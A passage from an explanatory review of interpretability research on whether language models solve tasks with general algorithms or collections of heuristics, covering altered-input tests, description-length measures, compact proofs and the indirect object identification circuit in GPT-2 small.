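However, changing the base changes the reference function, and a pocket calculator given 27 + 62 would also answer 89. A failure in base nine therefore doesn't show whether a mechanism is exact in base ten. The neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B have periods that suit base ten, so they would produce 89 even if they worked perfectly. To get the base-nine answer with these neurons, the model would have to convert 27 and 62 to their base-ten values, 25 and 56, add them to get 81, and convert 81 to 100 in base nine.

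Extra steps like these can lower accuracy even when the model uses the same method. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it completes a ten-step procedure correctly 90 per cent of the time and a twenty-step procedure 82 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't make the two versions of every task equally hard, and that sums in base nine have more digits on average.

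They also couldn't know how often the models had met the altered tasks in training. This problem grows as tests become popular. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) uses addition in the same five bases, and a newer model may have been trained on such examples. A high score in base nine would then be weaker evidence of a general method than it was in 2023.

### The same problem with other numbers

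GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) changes the names and numbers in word problems but keeps the rules the same. It has 50 new versions of each of 100 problems from GSM8K, a well-known collection of school mathematics. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, which generally did worse on the new versions, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of the models. They wanted to separate the effect of altering a problem from the effect of larger numbers. For each model, they fitted an equation of the form

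log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *d* + β*v* + λγ,

where *P* is the probability of a correct answer, *d* reflects how hard the original problem is, and *v* is 1 for an altered version and 0 for the original. The last term measures the size of the numbers, with γ being the sum of their base-10 logarithms (shifted to average zero). A problem containing 12 and 30 has a sum of 2.56, and one containing 120 and 300 has a sum of 4.56. If β is still clearly negative with this term included, larger numbers don't explain the whole drop.

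When the analysis left out number size, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase in the range of numbers. Once Długosz and colleagues accounted for this, the effect of altering the problem was no longer significant for four of the eight. This undermines a general conclusion about reasoning, but it doesn't prove there was no effect, since a small drop is hard to detect with only 100 original problems.

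The remaining drops seemed to have different causes. With the small model phi-2, the drop disappeared when the model wrote a Python program to do the calculation, which suggests it had trouble with arithmetic. With gemma-2b, the drop disappeared when the example solutions began by listing the given quantities, so the model may have been losing track of which number belonged to what. Two other models did worse on altered problems only with the original style of example solutions, and the team suspects these models were repeating patterns from training.

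Długosz and colleagues acknowledge that these diagnoses are guesses from behaviour, and all the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters. Still, the same kind of drop in performance can come from a calculation error, a mix-up of quantities or a memorized pattern, and only the last is clearly a heuristic in the usual sense.

### Labels for olympiad problems

Tests of newer models use much harder mathematics. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to predict whether a model that solves a problem will still solve it after the problem is changed. Many of the problems and models come from the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a contest for AI systems.

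The organizers write a short program for each problem to calculate the correct answer when the inputs change. One problem is to find the length of a certain segment from the side lengths of a triangle. Its program solves this in seven steps for any suitable side lengths, so the organizers can create as many versions as they want. They planned 180 such problems, half of them previously unpublished, and recruited mathematicians with olympiad experience to help. Other alterations rename variables, rephrase the text, add typing errors or irrelevant information, or move the same mathematics to another setting. Some remove a necessary premise to test whether the model detects that the problem has no solution.

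In the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, a competitor receives a problem, a model that solved it and a type of alteration. The correct label is "not robust" if the model fails on most of the altered versions, and "robust" otherwise. The organizers leave out unclear cases, including those where the model doesn't solve the original problem reliably. In May 2026, the challenge's website described a stricter standard, under which a robust model had to pass every check. So whether a model counts as robust depends on the threshold as well as the alterations.

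Štefánik and colleagues give examples of how much single problems can be affected:

| Model | Alteration | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Rephrased | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | Typing errors | 60% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | Renamed | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Expert changes that keep the answer the same | 70% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 | No solution | 100% | 10% |

These examples show that harmless changes could still mislead strong models in 2026. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because each row covers one problem and the organizers chose the examples to show that the alterations work. The scores are all multiples of ten, which suggests that some come from as few as ten attempts.

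Before the competition, the organizers tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. A probe of the model's internal state at the end of the problem predicted the label correctly 58.4% of the time (±7.5 points), barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier using signs of the model's confidence while it reasoned was correct 69.2% of the time (±10.1 points).

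The rules let competitors use any signal, including output token probabilities, so a winning method might predict failures well without revealing how the model reaches its answers. The organizers scheduled the final ranking for 1 December 2026 and a workshop for 11 or 12 December.

### Does the same mechanism still produce the answer?

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used a mechanistic test to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer altered prompts correctly. In one of the paper's five tasks, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits. The proposed algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one, and answers "yes" if both are true.

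Their main method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. On familiar prompts, use alignment search, the trained search for an algorithm's variables described above, to find where the model stores the results of the checks.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and save those internal values.
3. Copy them into runs on several familiar prompts that the model answered correctly, and work out what the algorithm would now answer.
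4. Score the new prompt by the share of runs that give the predicted answer.

A high score suggests the model is still using the algorithm, so its answer to the new prompt is probably right. To evaluate the method, the team took equal numbers of right and wrong answers and measured how often a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. For the price task, they compared ordinary prompts with prompts that used another currency sign, such as the lira's, instead of the dollar sign.

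| Method | Familiar prompts | Changed currency |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its first tokens | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Probe trained to spot right answers, last token of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The probe was the best of these methods on familiar prompts and the worst on altered ones. It had apparently learned signs of a right answer that were reliable only with dollars. Counterfactual simulation's performance dropped much less, and it was the best method in 8 of the 10 altered settings across the five tasks.

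The method did less well on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with subjects from law to abstract algebra. On familiar MMLU questions, it scored 0.785, while the model's confidence scored 0.810. The questions have little in common except their format, so the researchers could only propose a very incomplete algorithm. This limits the method's usefulness, because researchers most need a substitute for a known algorithm on tasks like this.

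Interchange intervention accuracy, the measure used in causal abstraction, can also fail. Higher accuracy usually went with better predictions, but some values in early layers had high accuracy and still predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these values easily even when its final answer is wrong. A mechanism can thus still work on an altered input while a later step fails, much as Llama-3.1-8B sometimes added months correctly but named the wrong month.

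### A heuristic that appeared only on new inputs

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, at every point in the string, no more brackets have closed than opened. In symbols, if *o*(*j*) and *c*(*j*) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first *j* symbols of a string of length *n*, the rules are

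counting: *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*)

nesting: *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*), and *o*(*j*) ≥ *c*(*j*) for every *j*.

The string "())(" satisfies only the counting rule, because its third symbol closes a bracket that was never open. The team kept such strings out of training and used 1,000 of them as the test. All the models had at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings, but on the test strings 66 models always followed the counting rule and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90 per cent of the time.

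Another 18 used an unintended rule, accepting a string if it began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it wrongly accepts about half of the invalid ones. The team suspects that the rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. So when a model uses a heuristic on altered inputs, we can't conclude that the same heuristic produced its earlier right answers.

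The team then used only familiar strings to try to predict which rule a model would follow. They looked for attention heads that, at the end of a string, separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the rest. Among the models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings, as the nesting rule requires. But 32 per cent of the models that rejected most of the new strings had no such head.

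The team tested the predictions on models they had set aside. Predictions based on the heads scored 0.85 on the scale Huang and colleagues used, and predictions based only on training settings, such as the number of layers, scored 0.95. But for combinations of settings absent from the data used to fit the predictions, those based on the heads still scored 0.73, while those based on settings alone fell to 0.54, about the same as guessing, so the heads added information that the settings couldn't supply.

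But some of these heads made models less likely to follow the nesting rule. The team ablated the attention patterns by making every head weight all earlier positions equally. Models with heads that consistently attended to the violations then followed the rule less often, while models with heads that switched their focus depending on the last bracket followed it more often. The same ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, so testing only on familiar strings would have missed most of its effect.

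Li and colleagues found a similar predictive pattern in 79 models that turned English statements into questions. However, ablating the relevant heads in those models made almost no difference. In both experiments, they could train many models and knew the competing rules in advance. A researcher with one large language model and no list of rules can't make the same comparison.

As with plus and quus, the training data doesn't determine which rule is right. The counting rule is a heuristic only if the reference function we choose is checking whether brackets are properly nested.

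### Passing with heuristics, failing with an algorithm

A large bag of heuristics can pass if the alterations happen to miss its gaps. Suppose a mechanism fails on a share ε of the inputs in a domain, and researchers test it on *n* inputs drawn at random. The probability that it passes every test is

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A model that fails on one input in a thousand still has a 37 per cent chance of getting all of 1,000 random questions right. Researchers can detect a particular heuristic much more reliably by choosing inputs on which it must fail, as the HANS test did for word overlap, but they have to guess the heuristic first. A model with separate rules for bases 8, 10 and 16 would also pass tests in all three without having a method that works in every base.

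A general mechanism can also fail on altered inputs. When Długosz and colleagues changed the style of the example solutions, Meta-Llama-3-8B often gave no answer, which is weak evidence about how it does mathematics. Researchers can reduce this problem by checking that the model understands the new wording, as Wu and colleagues did, and by repeating the original question to see how much its answers vary anyway.

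### When nobody knows the right answer

Researchers may know how the answers to two questions should be related even if they don't know the right answers. For example, a model that compares lengths by choosing the larger number will pick 110 cm over 1.2 m, in either order. But if we write 1.2 m as 120 cm, it will pick that length instead. The two answers conflict, so at least one must be wrong. We can tell this without knowing which length is greater, as long as we know that 1.2 m equals 120 cm.

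Conflicts like this set a minimum error rate. Each conflicting pair contains at least one wrong answer, so if a share *c* of the pairs conflict, at least *c*/2 of all the answers are wrong. For example, if 20 per cent of the pairs conflict, at least 10 per cent of the answers are wrong.

Consistent answers don't limit how many errors a model could be making, because a heuristic can be wrong in the same way every time. The word-overlap rule wrongly infers "The doctor paid the actor" from "The doctor was paid by the actor", and it makes the same mistake if we rewrite the premise as "The actor paid the doctor". Averaging over many attempts doesn't help with such errors either, since the model may repeat them each time.

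For open-ended tasks, researchers need to test input changes that should affect the answer as well as changes that shouldn't. If someone asks for advice about a contract, replacing the client's name should make no difference, but changing a deadline from a past date to a future one often should. A model that gives everybody the same advice would pass the first test and fail the second. Comparing the answers still requires judgement, because two pieces of advice can differ in wording, emphasis or even recommendation and both be reasonable.

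Counterfactual simulation can check consistency inside the model by copying its internal values from a new question into its runs on familiar questions, then comparing the results with the model's own answer to the new question. This doesn't require the right answer to the new question, but it does require familiar questions with known answers and a proposed algorithm for the task. Both are hard to find for a task like giving advice.

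## Can compression separate heuristics from general computation?

A complete table of subtractions for numbers up to 300 has 45,451 rows, while instructions for column subtraction take only a few sentences. A mechanism that follows a general rule should therefore have a shorter description than one that relies on many special cases, even when both give the same answers. This suggests that we can test a mechanism without starting from a known algorithm, by describing it as briefly as possible and measuring the length of the description.

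Description length is the number of bits needed to state a rule together with its exceptions. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities, so picking one possibility out of eight takes three bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives the standard formula for data *D* and a rule *H*:

description length = *L*(*H*) − log₂ *P*(*D* | *H*).

Here *L*(*H*) is the number of bits needed to state the rule, and *P*(*D* | *H*) is the probability that the rule assigns to the data. An answer that the rule predicts with certainty adds no bits to the total, one with a probability of one half adds one bit, and one with a probability of one eighth adds three.

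A rule is worth including if it saves more bits over all the questions than it takes to state. For example, knowing whether the answer to a subtraction is odd or even halves the number of candidates. This saves about one bit per question, or about 45,000 bits over the whole table, and the parity rule takes far fewer bits to state.

### Addition modulo 113 in bits

With a modulus of 113, there are 12,769 pairs of numbers. Each answer has 113 possible values and takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits to store, so a full table takes about 87,100 bits. Because *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a*, we can cut the table to 6,441 entries, or about 43,900 bits.

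In Python, the whole function is `(a+b)%113`, which takes nine characters, or 72 bits at the usual 8 bits per character. The number 113 needs only 7 bits.

A rough rule plus its exceptions takes fewer bits to describe than the table but more than the program. Suppose the rule is to add the numbers and ignore the wrapping. This is right for just over half of the pairs. For the other 6,328, it gives a number above 112, which can't be an answer. That identifies the exceptions, so we only have to list their correct answers, but the total is still about 43,200 bits.

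A bag of heuristics could do better. Suppose it has 200 unrelated rules that take 50 bits each to state, and together they get 99 per cent of the pairs right. Listing an exception means writing down both inputs and the correct answer, which takes 20.5 bits, so the 128 exceptions need about 2,600 bits.

| Description | Bits for the rule | Bits for listed answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 0 | 87,100 | 87,100 |
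| Table without repeats | A few | 43,900 | 43,900 |
| Add, ignoring the wrapping | 24 | 43,200 | 43,200 |
| 200 unrelated rules, 99% right | 10,000 | 2,600 | 12,600 |
| Program | 72 | 0 | 72 |

Description length can distinguish a collection of unrelated rules from the terms of one algorithm, which matching neurons to rules could not do. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied has hundreds of neurons, and each one alone favours many wrong answers. But its five frequencies take only 29 bits to state (each is one of 56), and we have to write down the formula for a wave only once.

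A general rule's advantage also depends on the size of the domain. With a modulus of 1,009, the full table takes more than 10 million bits, while the program grows by one character. With a modulus of 2, the table has four one-bit entries and is much shorter than the program.

All these figures describe the behaviour, meaning the answers. Researchers can also try to compress the network that produces the answers, or their explanation of the network, and the three lengths can differ greatly. A one-layer transformer for this task has roughly 200,000 weights. At 32 bits each, they take up over 6 million bits, more than 70 times as much as the full table.

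### Compressing a network as it groks

Most of those 6 million bits are noise left over from the random starting values and from training. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, developed a way to remove much of it before measuring a network's size:

1. Round the weights, and replace the weight matrices with simpler approximations where this saves space.
2. Accept the result only if the network's loss changes by less than a fixed tolerance.
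3. Compress the accepted weights with bzip2, an ordinary file-compression program.
4. Search for the amount of rounding and simplification that gives the smallest file.

DeMoss and colleagues trained transformers to add, subtract, multiply and divide modulo 113, using 20 or 30 per cent of the input pairs. In networks trained with some pressure towards simplicity, such as weight decay, the compressed size rose while the network memorized its training data and fell as it began to answer new questions correctly. Networks trained without such pressure never generalized, and their compressed size stayed large. They point out that memorization should have this effect, since a network that stores its data in a table only moves the bits from the data into the network.

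Detecting the rise and fall depends on a good compressor. Compressing the raw weights with bzip2 gave a file size that hardly changed during training. With rounding alone, the estimates were about twice as large as with the full method, and the rise and fall was no longer visible in the networks trained on addition or subtraction with weight decay.

The compressed size also measures the whole network at once. In the middle phase that Nanda and colleagues described, a network already has much of the general mechanism but still stores its memorized answers, so it would look complex. The later fall in size may mostly reflect the removal of those answers. A network that always answers 0 would also compress extremely well without having learned the rule, so the size is informative only together with the accuracy.

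### Short proofs as a test of an explanation

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) evaluates an explanation of a network by what it lets researchers prove. Researchers who understand how a network works should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. A good explanation gives a short proof of a tight lower bound on accuracy, meaning one close to the network's real accuracy.

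The team trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. The head's attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in that number, and the head copies the number it attends to most.

To construct a proof, the researchers write a program that calculates a score from a network's weights, and prove that this score never exceeds the network's accuracy. They then run the program. The full proof consists of this general argument and a record of the run, so its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

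Trying all 16.8 million inputs takes about 140 trillion operations and gives the exact accuracy. The team also proved that success on certain sequences with at most three different numbers guarantees success on the rest. Checking only those sequences takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3 per cent. In a third kind of proof, the researchers use the fact that the attention head gives little attention to numbers well below the largest, so they can treat those numbers as a group and assume the worst case among them. This takes about 2 million operations but guarantees only 70.2 per cent. Simplifying the attention head further lowered the guarantee to about 30 per cent.

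Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. Gross and colleagues measured understanding by how few numbers a proof left to fill in by observing the network, and shorter proofs left fewer. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that fitted the simplified description of attention more closely. But the guarantee also depends on the mathematician's technique, not just on the explanation. Without a careful method for bounding sums, the guarantee of 70.2 per cent would have been 34.9 per cent for about the same number of operations.

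The team calls the main obstacle structureless error. An explanation never fits a network exactly, and a proof has to allow for the worst combination of the small differences. Suppose 100 parts each differ from the explanation by 0.1, in random directions. The differences mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of around 1, but a proof that can't show why they cancel has to allow for a total of 10. In the trained networks, multiplying several approximated matrices led to a worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the real one. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

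### Proofs about addition and rearrangements

*Modular addition without black-boxes* applies this approach to networks that add modulo 59 with the pizza algorithm. The paper explains their 512 MLP neurons as a way of estimating an area. Each neuron has a phase φ and acts like one thin rectangle under a curve. With enough evenly spaced rectangles, the total approaches

∫ ReLU[cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] × cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

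where the integral runs over a full turn. The right-hand side is the familiar score that peaks at the correct answer. One formula thus replaces a list of hundreds of neurons, apart from the error of using a limited number of rectangles.

In the main network, that error was 3 to 5 per cent of the integral's average size. Without running every input, the team could prove only an upper bound of 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency. They could not efficiently show how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel, the same obstacle Gross and colleagues met.

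The analysis also found that most neurons contain a second, weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which a shorter explanation would have missed. This wave helps most when the two inputs are opposite each other on the circle, where the pizza algorithm fails. Because of these weak waves, the clock formula explains 98 per cent of the variance in the network's logits and the pizza formula only 86 per cent, although the main part of the MLP uses the pizza algorithm.

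*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* used proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. The paper's own explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, and checking it took about a third as long as trying every input. The older explanation, based on cosets, did not guarantee accuracy above 0 per cent for any network.

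This doesn't refute the coset explanation, which correctly describes many of the neurons. The paper acknowledges that researchers may be too pessimistic when they translate an informal explanation into a proof. A successful proof is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but a failed one is only weak evidence against it. Interventions, in this case, could seem to support a false explanation. The team repeated the experiments that had supported the coset explanation on a network where it could not be true, and got similar results.

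A bag of heuristics should need a longer proof than a general algorithm, because researchers have to check each unrelated rule and how it combines with the others. These proofs guarantee accuracy, so researchers need the reference function to write them. They also need a reference algorithm unless they have worked out the network's own algorithm.

### When the shortest rule is the shortcut

There is a mathematical reason to trust short rules. Suppose a rule takes *L* bits to state and correctly answers *n* training questions drawn at random. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new questions drawn in the same way is at most

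(*L* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *n*.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this standard result by using the fact that there are few short rules, so a bad one is unlikely to fit all the data by luck. For our 72-bit program and 2,554 training pairs, a fifth of the total, the error rate is at most 2.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A table of the same training answers takes about 17,400 bits, and the formula then gives an error bound above 1, which guarantees nothing. DeMoss and colleagues' most compressible networks were also too large for a similar formula to guarantee anything.

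But the guarantee covers only questions drawn in the same way as the training data. Yang and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that fits all the training data and is shorter than the true rule. In one of their examples, the true rule accepts any string of some zeros followed by the same number of ones. Among strings of up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify. Listing these two strings can be shorter than stating the rule, in which case anyone who always prefers the shortest description would choose the list, even though it wrongly rejects 000111.

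The team also tested this on small transformers that evaluated expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. One kind of network had access to all the earlier working at every step, while the other had access only to the part of the problem it was currently solving. In one experiment, the final answer in the training data always matched a value that appeared earlier in the working. Both kinds of network answered every question of this type correctly.

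When the match no longer held, the networks given all the working got 7 per cent right and gave the earlier value 92.7 per cent of the time. The networks for which that value was hidden got 87.3 per cent right. Five further experiments with other planted shortcuts had similar results. This is good evidence that networks use such shortcuts when they are available, but less direct evidence that they do so because the shortcuts are shorter, since the team measured the networks' answers and not the number of bits in each rule.

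The word-overlap heuristic for entailment shows how few bits a shortcut in language can require. It gives the wrong label for 261 of the 2,419 MNLI pairs it applies to, and marking which ones takes about 1,200 bits, the equivalent of 150 characters of text. That is too little text to explain enough English grammar to handle the exceptions. For these pairs alone, the heuristic with its list of exceptions is therefore the best description, even though it is wrong about English. But a model that has already learned grammar from other text would need far fewer extra bits to apply that grammar to entailment.

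### Short in which language?

The Python program for modular addition is short partly because Python has a symbol for remainders. In a language without one, we would have to write out how sums wrap around. We could also invent a language in which the word-overlap rule takes a single bit. The only restriction is that few rules can be short, since at most 2*ᵏ* can take *k* bits or less.

Switching between general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest program by a limited amount, because we can always add a program that translates one language into the other. But a translator may take thousands of bits, more than many of the differences we want to measure. Yang and colleagues also treat hiding the earlier working from a network as a change of language, because any rule that depends on the hidden text becomes infinitely long. In their experiments, whether the working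 was hidden largely determined whether a network learned the shortcut.

Researchers can also miss a short description that exists. The digits of π look random to a file-compression program, although a short program can generate them. No general method can find the shortest description of every piece of data, so compression gives only an upper limit on that description's length. Networks that multiply also looked complicated until researchers reordered the numbers. A short description is therefore evidence for a general mechanism, but a long one may mean only that nobody has found the right way to describe the network yet.

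An explanation has to be in a language that people understand. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) divide the description length of a network's behaviour into the length of the explanation and the length of the corrections needed where it differs from the network. They suggest limiting the errors first, then looking for the shortest explanation within that limit. Without a limit, the shortest explanation of part of a network could be "a mathematical function", which is true but useless. They accept that the length depends on the reader, since an explanation that uses the Fourier transform has to be longer for a beginner than for a mathematician.

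### Rules with real exceptions

When the task is adding numbers, an exception to a proposed rule means that the rule is wrong, but in language, exceptions can be part of the correct answer. Most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", but a couple of hundred do not. The shortest full description would combine the general rule with smaller ones, such as the change from "sing" to "sang" and "ring" to "rang". It would also include exceptions to the smaller rules, such as "bring" becoming "brought", and a list of cases like "go" and "went".

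The shortest description that gives the right form of every English verb looks like a bag of heuristics, with rules of different sizes that overlap and sometimes conflict. If researchers found such a mixture inside a language model, they could not conclude from its length alone that the model lacked a general method. They would have to compare it with the shortest description of English itself, which nobody knows.

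### Measurements on open-ended text

The behaviour is the easiest part to measure on ordinary text. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that a language model's probabilities give any text a code length in bits. This is the model's usual loss, summed over the tokens and expressed in bits. It measures how well the model predicts the text but doesn't show how the model does it, because a model that has memorized a passage also gives it a short code.

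Researchers have also compressed language models. According to DeMoss and colleagues, Lotfi and colleagues produced the first informative guarantees of this kind for large language models in 2024. Lotfi and colleagues trained the models in a restricted way that made them highly compressible. The guarantees concern how well a model predicts new text from the same source, which it could do with general rules, heuristics or both.

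Another approach, which doesn't compress the weights, trains a network on the first part of the data, counts the bits needed to correct its predictions for the next part, adds that part to the training data and repeats. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) add up these bits and subtract the number that the fully trained network would need. The difference reflects how much the network had to learn. Its correlations with the gap between training and test performance were above 0.9, but the experiments used two image datasets and no text. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) uses a similar quantity to estimate how much generalizable information a model absorbs. Neither measure distinguishes a thousand narrow rules from one broad rule, because both could contain the same amount of information.

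There is less evidence on explanations of language models. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) includes description length in a test of explanations that highlight important parts of a prompt. These highlights show which words mattered, but they don't describe a mechanism, so we can't use them to compare the description lengths of competing mechanisms.

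*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) comes closer by extending compact proofs to small language models, mainly a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. A crosscoder is a separate network that reconstructs a model's internal values at many layers from a limited number of active features. The proof bounds the model's loss on a collection of text, so researchers don't need a correct answer to every prompt.

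The difficulty is again that errors accumulate. If each layer could at most double an error from the layer before, ten layers could multiply it by 1,024. Errors also arise when several features affect the same neuron, because their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. The team therefore trained crosscoders to concentrate each neuron's input in one feature. In one test on the middle layer, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron preserved 63 per cent of the performance that the full set of features recovered, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary crosscoder. These methods gave informative bounds for individual MLP layers, but not for a whole model.

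## What do these tests show for one language task, picking the right name in a sentence?

A language model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object of "gave". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out much of how GPT-2 small does it in *Interpretability in the Wild*, and the task has become the most common test for methods that search for circuits.

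Picking the right name lies between arithmetic and open-ended language. Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with common first names, places and objects. Every sentence introduces two people and then repeats the name of the one who gives or says something, so the right name to come next is the other person's. In ordinary text, "John gave a drink to" could also continue with "her", "the cashier" or "everyone". GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3 per cent of sentences, but the right name's average probability was only 49 per cent. The task has a single right answer because researchers compare only the two names and ignore the rest of the vocabulary.

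The choice of sentences matters too. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name only 57 per cent of the time, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent. The 57 and 99.3 per cent figures both measure how often the model prefers the right name to the other one, so different prompts presumably explain most of the gap between them.

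### Find the repeated name, suppress it, copy the other

The proposed algorithm finds all the names in the sentence, removes any that appear more than once, and outputs the one that remains. In GPT-2 small, three main groups of attention heads carry this out:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record where it was. Some induction heads supply the same information by another route.
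2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) read this record and reduce the next group's attention to "John".
3. Name mover heads, also at "to", then attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, including backup heads and some that lower the logit of the right name. With all other heads ablated, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the difference between the two names' logits. Wang and colleagues also checked completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, which should affect both equally if the circuit is complete. For most sets of heads it did. But a targeted search found sets whose removal affected the two very differently, with a gap of up to 87 per cent of the original logit difference, so the circuit leaves out parts of the model that contribute to the task.

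The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, which kept running in all these experiments. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm to the model's performance, but removing them all left it unable to do the task. The team used mean ablation, averaging over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. These averages still contain information that a name should come next. The circuit therefore helps explain why the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", but not why it predicts a name at all.

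### The name that appears only once

Within the templates, "copy the name that appears only once" is right for every sentence, so it is a reference algorithm for that domain. In English generally, it is a heuristic:

| Sentence | Names that appear once | Sensible answer |
|---|---|---|
| "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Mary | Mary |
| "John was thirsty, so Mary took John to a café and gave a drink to" | Mary | John |
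| "Mary and John went out. Mary felt faint, so John gave a drink to" | None | Mary |
| "When Mary, Sam and John went out, John gave a drink to" | Mary and Sam | Either |

As with subtraction, the verdict depends on the domain, and it also depends on which rule the model follows. Wang and colleagues describe the task as choosing the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. This subject rule and the repeated-name rule agree on every template sentence, but only the subject rule gives the sensible answer in the second and third rows. To learn which rule describes GPT-2 small better, researchers have to test it on sentences outside the templates.

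### When both names appear twice

When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the receiver again, so that both names appeared twice, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Extra length wasn't the cause, because the figure was only 0.4 per cent when the added sentence mentioned the giver instead. Repetition clearly affects the model's choice, but the model still chose correctly in about three quarters of the cases where both names appeared twice and the repeated-name rule gives no answer.

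Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit itself on such sentences. The table gives the average value of the right name's logit minus the wrong name's.

| Times the right name appears | Whole model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
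| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit outperformed the whole model on sentences that repeat both names, where its supposed algorithm should fail. In the template sentences, only "John" appears twice, so the circuit includes connections into the duplicate token heads from the second "John" but not from any other name. Ablating the other connections caused the unexpected result, because it removes the information that "Mary" is also repeated and the circuit can then suppress only "John". In the intact model, one S-inhibition head divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names, but in the isolated circuit it strongly favours "John". A circuit can therefore pass a test on altered inputs because of how researchers isolated it.

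Nainani and colleagues then restored the connections from the extra mentions of "Mary". This added 10 connections to the original 110 when her name appeared twice, and 20 when it appeared three times. The new circuits matched the model much better and used the same 26 heads, which the team takes as evidence that the circuit generalizes.

The heads generalize, but the three-step description doesn't, because it marks both names for removal and doesn't determine which one remains. The model may choose partly by the order of the names, which would be another rough cue. It did better when the receiver came first, and one early head attends mostly to whichever name appears first. The team left the full mechanism to later work.

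### Seven versions of the same task

The model may process sentences differently even within the original templates. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for every sentence in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups depending on whether the giver or the receiver came first. In Pythia-160M, they formed smaller groups based on the sentences' wording.

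In GPT-2 small, the same name mover head was active in both groups but received different signals. When the receiver came second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden", several heads marked "Kelly" as the second item of a pair. When the receiver came first, that mark would have picked out the wrong person, and the name mover head instead received vaguer signals about repetition and parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive but not conclusive. If the descriptions are right, the circuit contains a cue that works for only one of the two name orders and some mechanism that determines when to use it.

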